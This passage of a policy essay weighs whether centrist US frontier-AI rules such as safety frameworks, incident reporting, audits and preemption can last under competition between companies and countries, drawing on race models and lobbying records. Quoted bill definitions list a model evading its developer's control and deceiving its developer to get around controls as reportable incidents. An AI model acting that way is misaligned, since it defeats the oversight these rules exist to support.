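# Whether centrist AI governance proposals can last politically while developers and countries compete

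## What counts as a centrist AI rule, and what it means for one to last

Centrist proposals for governing AI put duties on the companies that build the most capable systems, without halting their work or requiring a government licence for every model. Most of these duties concern openness, such as publishing a plan for handling severe risks, reporting serious incidents and, in newer proposals, letting an outside body check what the company does. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws like this, and a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would write similar duties into federal law. People disagree about how long such rules can last. Companies compete with one another, and so do the governments that write the rules, so there is always some company or government with a reason to seek weaker ones.

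### Between no new rules and a pause

At one end of the debate are accelerationists, who hold that faster AI development with few new rules is the better policy. In *The End of the AI Binary*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) describes them as wanting even highly capable models in use quickly, so that the benefits spread. This side also has a safety argument. Winter and Bullock (2026) concede in *Radical Optionality* that a company whose model causes a catastrophe damages its own reputation and invites regulation, which gives it a motive to be careful. They think this motive is too weak, because competitors push the company to move fast and the worst harms fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

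The proposals at the other end are a pause, meaning a halt to some or all frontier development, and general licensing, under which a developer needs government permission before it releases a model. Winter and Bullock treat moratoriums and strict precautionary rules as the opposite of leaving matters to the market. They object that strict rules may send development to countries with less oversight, and that precaution gives little help in deciding what to regulate while the risks are uncertain. Something like licensing has already had a trial under the Trump administration, which began as a champion of fast development. In June 2026 its officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the result a de facto licensing scheme.

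A centrist (or moderate) rule is a safeguard, binding or voluntary, that falls between these positions. It adds a duty that accelerationists would leave out, but it usually lets the developer decide whether to build and release a model.

The middle ground is wide, and many people claim it. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, by Google's president of global affairs (Walker, 2026), proposes a "middle way" in which an industry-backed body under federal oversight sets standards and verifies voluntary audits. *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (Carvão, Atir and Ancheva, 2025) describes a "third way" that combines standards written jointly by government and industry, a market in audits, and legal liability for harm. Winter and Bullock would have governments collect information and build expertise now, at negligible cost to companies, so that they can regulate competently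 later if needed. ARI's blueprint (2026) is stricter than any of these, with federal minimum standards that every covered developer's safety plan must meet and independent checks on compliance. The main disagreement is over who decides whether a company's precautions are good enough, which calling a proposal the middle way doesn't settle.

The line from "no new rules" to "pause" also leaves some people out. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of manifesto-style texts about AI, describes three groups: accelerationists, those who fear human extinction, and critical scholars, who care most about present harms rooted in inequality. A rule against discrimination by hiring software, for example, has no obvious place on that line, and the centrist package mostly ignores it.

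### The usual package

The central item is the safety framework, a developer's written plan for finding severe risks in its models and acting on them. California's SB 53, the first US law specifically on frontier AI safety, requires large developers to publish one, as does the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the plan must cover how the company assesses catastrophic risk, protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, responds to incidents, and decides on release and internal use. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's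 control.

Incident reporting rules require developers to tell a public authority when something has gone badly wrong. The bill's list of incidents includes theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a designed test and shows that the danger has materially increased. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the state laws with an earlier federal draft from June 2026, California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

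Whistleblower protection bars a company from punishing an employee who reports a danger or a violation. The other duties depend on it because outsiders have few other ways to learn that a company has stopped following its own plan. California and Illinois also require large developers to give staff an internal channel for anonymous reports.

An independent audit is a check by an outside body on whether a developer does what its framework promises, or on whether the framework, if faithfully followed, controls the risk well enough. The FRONTIER Act would have auditors check large developers' compliance every year. For the very largest, an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether the framework is adequate. To pass, the precautions must be good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor can establish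 from records that a test took place, but competent people will disagree about how to weigh benefits against catastrophe.

Few laws or bills contain every item. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no section on whistleblowers.

All these duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Lawmakers usually identify them with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The common figure is 10^26 operations, which ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach if they ran continuously. Many laws add a test of company size. In the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, while a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion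 and has spent at least $10 billion. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would go further and aim frontier law at large developers as companies, rather than at particular models or uses. It would leave narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, to other rules. A size limit also has a political advantage, because start-ups can support a rule that doesn't apply to them.

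In the United States, preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Ceiling preemption stops states from going beyond the federal rule, and floor preemption overrides only weaker state laws. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident. A ceiling would override New York's 72-hour limit, while a floor would leave it in force and override only a looser limit, such as 30 days. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would bar new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that Trahan proposed in November to turn that clause into a floor.

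### A centre that moves

What counts as moderate depends on the year. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Opponents attacked it as too heavy, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, left out the audits and became law in 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes more generally that the heaviest state approaches failed while more moderate ones passed.

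Yet by July 2026 a Republican and a Democrat were jointly sponsoring a federal bill with yearly audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model for up to 90 days at a time, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. In September Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, named disclosure and third-party auditing as measures that both large developers and safety advocates already back (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SB 1047 would also have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the 2026 bill has no such general ban. But audits have clearly moved from the strict side of the argument to the middle.

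Frazier attributes a similar shift in the White House to evidence about what new models could do. British government tests in spring 2026 indicated that an attacker with little skill could use the latest systems for extensive cyberattacks, and an administration with a fiercely accelerationist reputation began to consider reviewing models before release. The political centre also differs by place. CSIS finds that the European Union's regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law, so a rule that looks moderate in Washington can look light in Brussels. Because a law can stay just as strict while the centre moves, the fair way to judge whether it has lasted is to compare it with its original form rather than with the current centre.

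### Three tests of durability

The sponsors of the June 2026 draft said that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". Lasting in that sense means staying on the books, but a rule can also fail in less visible ways. Durability therefore has three tests: whether a rule stays in force, stays as strict, and still changes what developers do.

*The text stays in force.* A rule fails this test if lawmakers repeal it, a court strikes it down or a federal law preempts it. Frazier doubts that executive action will last, because what a president does without clear legal authority may not survive. He also wants Congress to put expiry dates and review periods into any system for vetting models, so that it does not stay fixed on old threats. A rule with an expiry date still lasts if lawmakers review it at the end of its term and renew it.

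*The duties are not loosened.* Lawmakers can weaken a statute without repealing it by lengthening its deadlines, cutting its fines or narrowing its scope. Colorado did something similar in May 2026, when it replaced its broader 2024 AI Act with a version based on giving notice. A privacy group said the change removed important safety and testing requirements. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, so coverage could shrink without a vote in Congress. Raising a threshold loosens the duties if it exempts a developer that poses the same danger as before. Not every increase would do this, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms.

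*Conduct changes.* An invented case shows how a rule can pass the first test and fail this one. A state requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and post any change within 30 days. One company's framework promises six weeks of outside testing before each release. After a rival releases a stronger model, the company rewrites its framework to promise "testing of appropriate length", posts the change on time and tests its next model for four days. An auditor confirms that it followed its framework. The law is unchanged and nobody has broken it, but the testing its supporters hoped to secure is almost gone.

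This last test is the hardest to apply because it requires comparing what companies do under the law with what they would have done anyway. A law that only writes down current practice changes nothing at first, but it may matter later if it stops a company from abandoning that practice under pressure. According to ARI, all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety commitments or found ways around them in the past two years, and no outside standard stopped them. ARI advocates stricter rules, so it has reason to stress that record, but if its account is accurate, a law that only held conduct steady would be an achievement.

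### Two competitions

Race dynamics are the pressure to cut safeguards for fear that a rival who cuts them will get ahead. When firms or governments respond to their rivals' cuts with cuts of their own, the result is a race to the bottom. The pressure works differently between companies than between countries, and a remedy that works for one may not work for the other.

Two competing companies might each prefer that both spend six weeks testing a model before release. But a company that tests alone gives its rival a six-week lead, so each has a reason to skip the testing whatever it expects the other to do. A law can fix this if it binds both companies and the government enforces it, because neither then loses ground to the other by obeying.

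No legislature can do the same for competition between countries. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, contrasts two stories that American policymakers tell. In one, AI is so dangerous that the world should slow down and cooperate to keep control of it. In the other, China is an adversary to beat, and pre-release safety rules are roadblocks. The group observes that many leading players want to believe both. An agreement between governments could in principle do for countries what a statute does for companies, but each side would need a way to check that the other complied. A paper from the Hoover Institution argues that this verification problem sets AI apart from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

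Competition between developers and competition between countries also reinforce each other. A company that dislikes a domestic rule can argue that the rule helps a foreign rival, and a government that fears that rival will be inclined to listen.

Four views of what this pressure does to moderate rules run through the debate:

- Competition will wear the rules away, because every company and government that fears falling behind has a reason to weaken them.
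- The rules can last despite competition, because they cost the largest developers little and enough companies, voters and politicians of both parties have reasons to keep them.
- The rules will survive on paper but lose their force, as companies learn to satisfy the wording while doing what they would have done anyway.
- The rules need an agreement between rivals, because nobody will keep up a costly safeguard for long without some assurance that competitors are doing the same.

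## The view that competition will wear moderate rules away

People who expect moderate rules to erode can argue that the fear of falling behind is enough to erode them, even if companies and governments have nothing against safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. President Trump withdrew a draft executive order on frontier models in 2026, saying he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership. In June he issued a scaled-back version that asks developers to share models with federal evaluators voluntarily.

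### A game with two developers

A simple hypothetical game shows where the pressure comes from. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep or cut a costly safeguard, such as lengthy testing before release. The numbers show how good each developer considers its own result, counting both profit and safety, with A's number listed first.

| | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
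| **A cuts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A gets 4 by cutting it and 3 by keeping it. If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 0 by keeping. Cutting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both cut and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both kept the safeguard.

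If a law imposes a fine of 2 on any developer that cuts the safeguard, cutting it while the rival keeps it brings 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from keeping it. Cutting it when the rival also cuts brings 1 − 2 = −1, which is less than the 0 from keeping it. Keeping the safeguard is then the dominant strategy for both firms, and each gets 3. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect. So far, this is a good argument for regulation.

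A problem arises if B is outside the law, perhaps because it is in another country. B pays no fine, so it still cuts the safeguard. A keeps the safeguard and gets 0, because cutting would now bring it −1. If A's government repealed the law, A would cut as well and get 1. That potential gain creates pressure to repeal, even though repeal would lower the two developers' total from 4 to 2, because neither A nor A's government cares about B's loss.

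A would gain far more if the law were extended to B, since it would then get 3. A company in this position therefore has a reason to ask for a wider rule as well as a reason to ask for none. But a legislature can't extend its law to a foreign company's laboratory, and it can repeal the law by a vote, so those who predict erosion expect companies to push for repeal.

Only the order of the numbers matters, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says of its own version of the game. The paper also disputes that order, at least for countries. It argues that racing may bring less benefit than its advocates think and makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, a country that cuts its safeguards may get the payoff of 4 only briefly before its rival follows and both get 1. In a single round, the rival's response comes too late to change anyone's choice, but over several years it could matter a great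 deal. In one version of the game, trust alone is enough to keep both sides careful.

### What the formal models add

The best-known formal model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team also chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

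A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When *μ* is large, differences in skill tend to decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

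Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the second-best by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can match its score only by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. Up to that level the runner-up has no reason to compete for first place, so Δ/*e* is the most safety the leader can choose without being challenged. A smaller lead therefore makes disaster more likely, even though no team in the model is careless. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.6 leaves a 40% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance.

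Armstrong and his co-authors compare three cases that differ in what the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams or giving them more information generally raises the risk here. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and they seldom beat a large field. Letting teams know one another's capabilities, rather than only their own, can also make the race safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

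The finding about information is a problem for moderate rules, which consist largely of disclosure. In this model, publishing a safety plan could make the race more dangerous if rivals can learn from it how much progress its author has made. But the result depends on the strong assumptions that there is a single prize, each team chooses its safety level once, only the winner's precautions matter, and the team with the highest score is certain to win.

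Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption of a certain winner. In their model of two competing states, the weaker one can win by luck, and what they call decisiveness is how much a small lead improves the odds. States that discover their capabilities are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities usually lowers the risk, contrary to what Armstrong and his co-authors mostly found.

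*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives further support for openness. It models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and both firms risk disaster whenever the leader's capability runs ahead of it. The paper compares two simple patterns, racing and pacing, where pacing means that a leader pauses to let safety research catch up. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, either pattern can hold at intermediate levels, and only pacing is stable when the risk is high. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a time, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

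In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a large enough shared danger can restrain competitors without any law. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe reduces every player's payoff by the same amount whether that player waits or deploys, so the players race however bad the catastrophe would be. The two models differ on whether a developer can make itself safer by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses reduces its own danger, at least until its rival catches up. A developer that believes someone else will cause the catastrophe anyway has no such reason to wait.

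*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms may keep racing even when they expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as humans) to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In the paper's model, as in most cases of the older model, more firms mean more danger. But the paper also finds that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving carefully, its rivals should slow down too.

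Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that each put half their computing power into making their models more capable. When one of them almost stops this research, the other two cut their share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas the same limit imposed on all three would bring it down to 6%, so one laboratory's restraint achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would. These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because the starting figure of 75% comes from another group's scenario.

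In some models, competitors do not always rush. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that the advantage of going first can cause premature release, but that a firm may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments. In the international model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing country that is only moderately hostile to the leader leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up.

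All of this is theory, and there is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their chance of a setback at the end. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

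The experimenters had predicted that players would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. Looking for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also seemed more likely to choose it, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The link with the opponent's last move fits the erosion view well, but the experimenters found it after their planned tests had failed, the players were not running companies, and a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk.

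### National interest and the benefits of AI

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, gives two reasons why governments may find restraint hard to keep up. One is national self-interest, and the other is the benefits of AI.

He argues that self-interested nations comply with agreements only when compliance requires little sacrifice. His example is climate policy. Cutting emissions imposes immediate costs on identifiable groups of voters, while the benefits arrive later and spread to countries that did nothing, and governments have repeatedly missed or revised the targets they signed. He expects AI to be harder still, because a country that holds back gives up military and intelligence advantages as well as economic ones. The burden would also be uneven, because outsiders could see whether an open democracy was complying but would have to take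 a closed state's word for it. An agreement might therefore bind only the countries its drafters worry about least.

Koonin's argument from benefits is about domestic politics. Few people lose anything when their country gives up a nuclear weapons programme, but limits on AI would delay better diagnostics, new drugs and improved weather forecasts, so doctors, farmers and software developers would have reason to oppose them. Koonin doubts that any administration could hold out against such a broad group indefinitely. He grants that many Americans are angry about AI, but he thinks they object mainly to how companies and public bodies use it and to its energy use, and don't want the country to fall behind in developing it.

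Koonin's argument about benefits applies only to rules that hold development back, and most of the centrist package does not slow it. Publishing a safety plan does not deprive anyone of a cancer test, and doctors have no particular reason to lobby against incident reports.

His own recommendations reflect this difference. He opposes attempts to control AI development worldwide and thinks mandatory safety tests before release are unlikely to work. Yet he would require frontier laboratories in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, and to make them available in confidence to a government body. He also sees merit in a supervisor that, like a bank examiner, could require a laboratory to reduce a danger before it became a public crisis. This is close to the moderate position. He warns, however, that record-keeping duties can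 become what he calls "compliance theater", and that a laboratory that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or release its models openly. So although he expects burdensome restraints to fail, he still favours transparency, provided it places little burden on laboratories.

### How close the competitors are

The pressure depends heavily on how far the leader is ahead of the next competitor. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a leader whose advantage is at least as large as the enmity between the teams takes complete precautions, and one with no advantage takes none. In Gan's calibration, three level laboratories each have a one-in-three chance of winning the market, while a laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance.

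People who argue about the race with China often cite figures for the size of each country's industry. Brookings' *The global AI race*, a late 2024 commentary that favoured light regulation, reported that 73% of large language models came from the United States and 15% from China. It put private investment in AI in 2023 at $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. These figures are old for a fast-moving field, and they don't measure how far one country's best model is ahead of the other's. A country could produce most of the world's models while its best one was only weeks ahead of a foreign competitor.

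The quantities that matter are how long the best model stays ahead of the second-best, how often the lead changes, and how soon freely downloadable models match the leaders. The last directly affects moderate rules because once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run it, including people and companies not covered by any safety plan or audit. If open models trail the leaders by only a short time, a safeguard on the leading systems provides little more than that short delay, and its opponents can ask why domestic companies should pay for it.

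Even a careful comparison of released models can be misleading, because companies often use stronger systems internally. A company that looks comfortably ahead may suspect that a rival is about to overtake it, and act on that suspicion. Incident reports and published safety plans could reduce this uncertainty between companies under the same law, but an American company cannot use them to learn about a foreign laboratory that files no reports.

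### Whether moderate rules cost enough speed to matter

The erosion argument also requires that the rules slow a developer down enough to be worth fighting, and this is its weakest step. In the two-developer game, the safeguard was burdensome by assumption. Suppose instead that the rule is light. Both firms still get 3 when both keep it, but a firm that cuts alone gets only 3.1, the one it leaves behind gets 2.8, and if both cut they get 2.9 each. Cutting is still dominant, and a firm under the rule with a rival outside it still gains by repeal, but it gains 0.1 instead of 1. The cost of a lobbying campaign or damage to its reputation could easily exceed that gain.

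Direct compliance costs seem small for large developers. The Brookings commentary, which warned against new rules, repeated an estimate that complying with the European Union's AI Act would cost each company about €400,000 (some $423,000). That is about 0.04% of $1 billion, the spending level at which the FRONTIER Act starts to treat a developer as large. The comparison is only a rough guide to scale because the European law imposes different duties. The commentary also accepted that reporting costs tend not to affect big technology firms and fall mostly on start-ups, which the size thresholds in centrist laws are meant to exempt.

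Complying with rules can take time as well as money, and Gan's model allows a rough estimate of how much a delay would help a developer's rivals. In his calibration, moving one percentage point of a laboratory's computing power out of capability research delays the laboratory by 0.11 months, or about three days. Each month of delay improves a rival's odds against it by about 8%, so three days improve them by less than 1%. Writing a safety plan and reporting incidents seems very unlikely to take even one percent of a frontier developer's computing power.

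Other parts of the centrist package could put a laboratory at a greater disadvantage. By the same formula, if six weeks of testing delayed a laboratory by that long, a rival's odds would improve by about 11%. A 90-day suspension of work, which the FRONTIER Act would allow in an emergency, would improve them by about 25%. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because Gan chose the value of a head start to make his model reproduce an assumed speed of racing. But under most changes to the model, a three-month delay would still help a rival far more than a three-day one.

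A requirement to do more safety work does not have to slow research. In Gan's model, when every laboratory raises its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the laboratories also increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the difference from the computing power that serves customers. The model understates the cost of safety work because it leaves out the revenue that customers bring. Gan also models the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord sets no limit on speed and does nothing to slow the race in his model, so a company that wants to move quickly has little reason to abandon it.

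Those who expect erosion have two good replies. The first is that rules can hurt a company without slowing it. The Brookings commentary objected to a 2024 Commerce Department disclosure rule because it could expose proprietary technology. A developer in a close race might care more about its secrets than about its compliance budget. The centrist proposals differ on disclosure. The records Koonin proposes would stay confidential, while California's safety frameworks are public.

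The other reply is that politicians respond to the burden they fear a rule will impose, and they rarely have a good estimate of the real one. Koonin describes the administration as resisting even voluntary oversight, which no company has to accept. If mentioning China is enough to weaken such a measure, a light burden protects a rule less than estimates of that burden suggest. The same fear can also help a rule, because an opponent who says that requiring a few reports will lose the race has to explain how.

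Competition should therefore put more pressure on some rules in the package than on others. A developer gains little from the repeal of a duty to publish a plan or report an incident. It gains much more from removing an auditor who can find its precautions inadequate shortly before a release, or an official who can halt its work for 90 days while a foreign competitor carries on. If competition does wear moderate rules down, it is likely to weaken those stricter powers first.

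## The view that moderate rules can last despite competition

People who expect moderate rules to last can accept that competition creates pressure against safeguards but doubt that the pressure on moderate rules is strong. In the light-rule version of the two-developer game, a company gained only 0.1 from repeal. They also argue that a large market can spread its rules to companies elsewhere, that developers want predictable law, and that more people's jobs come to depend on a rule once it is in force.

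### Rules that cost little

CSIS observes that the state laws that passed largely mirror what the industry already does. If a company would publish a safety framework anyway, repeal would only free it from having to follow the form the law prescribes.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, estimated that complying with an early version of New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At an assumed $300 an hour, the top of that range comes to $843,000. Both New York and California count a developer as large once its yearly revenue reaches $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The smallest such company would therefore spend at most about 0.17% of its revenue on compliance that year.

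The method behind the estimate is weak, because the hours came from asking language models to read the bill. A companion piece, AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable". But the estimate would have to be about thirty times too low for the cost to reach even 5% of that company's revenue.

An estimate from the other side of the argument is also small. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), which recommended stricter rules, estimated that complying with the most demanding draft of the European law would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats a higher estimate, that the law could add as much as 17% to development costs. Combined with the earlier estimate of €400,000, that percentage implies a development budget of only about €2.4 million,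 whereas supporters of SB 53 said, in an analysis by the California Legislature, that the companies it covers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

The burden of an audit is harder to estimate. A thorough audit takes up the time of the researchers who built the model, and a developer may mind that more than the fee.

### How one market's rule can travel

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described what he called the California effect, after the state's car emissions standards. When a large, wealthy market adopts a strict standard, manufacturers elsewhere redesign their products to keep selling there. Once they have paid for the redesign, they have less reason to fight the same standard at home, and may even want it because it puts rivals who have not paid at a disadvantage. The effect depends on the market being too valuable to leave and on compliance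 costs being small relative to sales there. It also works better for standards on products than for rules on how factories make them, because an importing government has little power over foreign factories.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford explained in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) how European Union rules come to govern companies worldwide without a treaty. She lists five conditions for this to happen, and frontier AI in the US states meets some of them better than others.

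| Condition | What it requires | Frontier AI in the US states |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving costs a company more than complying | Met by the largest states |
| Regulatory capacity | Officials can check and enforce the rule | Doubtful for technical reviews |
| Strict standards | The government wants tougher rules than others have | Partly met, since the laws are modest |
| Inelastic targets | Companies can't escape the rule by moving | Mostly met |
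| Non-divisibility | One standard everywhere is cheaper than several | Met for training and testing, less so for release |

Moving would do little to help a developer avoid New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law covers frontier developers that make their models available in the state. A laboratory that moved to Texas or Singapore would still have to comply or give up its New York users. This weakens Koonin's warning that a laboratory could move abroad to avoid supervision, although a state would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no staff or assets in the state.

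Non-divisibility holds because developers usually train a frontier model once and serve it everywhere. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* predicts that companies won't keep different safety practices for different states, so SB 53 in effect sets a national standard. Reporting deadlines might work the same way. In *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, lockestep1776, a pseudonymous advocate of a national law, argues that New York's 72-hour limit has already left California's 15-day limit with no practical effect. That goes too far, since a company could still wait until the fifteenth day to report to California, but it would already have done most of the work of reporting for New York.

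Release is easier to divide by country, since a company can offer a model in one and withhold it from another. This gives the company leverage over governments that want the model. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, Europe's wish for access to the most advanced systems, including Anthropic's Mythos, helped soften its position on AI rules. The Brussels effect depends on companies needing access to a market more than buyers there need their products, which may not be true for the best models.

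When several large states impose the same duty on companies, a company gains little by persuading one of them to drop it. Suppose California, New York and Illinois each have a 20% chance of repealing the duty over some period. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all three would repeal it would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. Legislatures copy one another and hear from the same lobbyists, so the true chance would be higher. Congress could also override all three states with a single law.

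### Reverse federalism

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants states to pass matching laws until they add up to a national standard, an approach he calls reverse federalism. His *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) lists the laws' shared core as public safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said he was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's support because the bill adds mandatory outside audits to the duties in California and New York. In September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments and one on standards for AI auditors (Forkast, 2026).

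Developers benefit from predictable rules. If states pass matching laws, a developer can write one framework and train its staff in one reporting procedure. This gives it a reason to oppose any state law that departs from the pattern.

But developers can want uniform rules without wanting strict ones, because a single weak federal law would be just as predictable. OpenAI's record fits this reading. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reported that the company asked the federal government in March 2025 to preempt state AI laws. Politico described reverse federalism as a backup strategy that OpenAI took up while the industry's push for a friendly federal law was faltering. Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC, a political committee with no limit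 on its spending, that is trying to get state laws preempted. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* treats the whole effort as lobbying for favourable rules.

Lehane still wants a federal law, and he warns states against "policy creep" beyond the core. Axios concludes that the leading laboratories accept a de facto standard because they find it acceptable and know how hard a federal one would be to pass. On that account, their support is real but could weaken if a looser national law became feasible.

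The patchwork of state laws that companies fear may also be smaller than they suggest. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites a survey of the 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. That weakens the case for preemption, but it also makes harmonising state laws less valuable to the companies.

A more cynical reason for large companies to like regulation is that its fixed costs hurt smaller rivals more. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened US banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised compliance costs for 90% of small banks, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines.

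The frontier AI laws create less of this advantage. New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use or build on other developers' models, and its heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue. If compliance cost $1 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. Even 0.2% is unlikely to decide who wins the market. The Brookings explainer reports a different worry, that companies will arrange their business to stay just under the thresholds.

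The exemptions may do more than any handicap to rivals to help the rules last, because they leave most businesses with no reason to join a campaign for repeal.

### Rules that create their own defenders

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way a law, once in force, changes the politics around it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik applied the idea to reforms that spread their benefits thinly over the public and put their burdens on organised groups. Such a reform can pass while public attention is high, but the attention fades and the organised groups return to oppose it, so whether it lasts depends on what has changed in the meantime.

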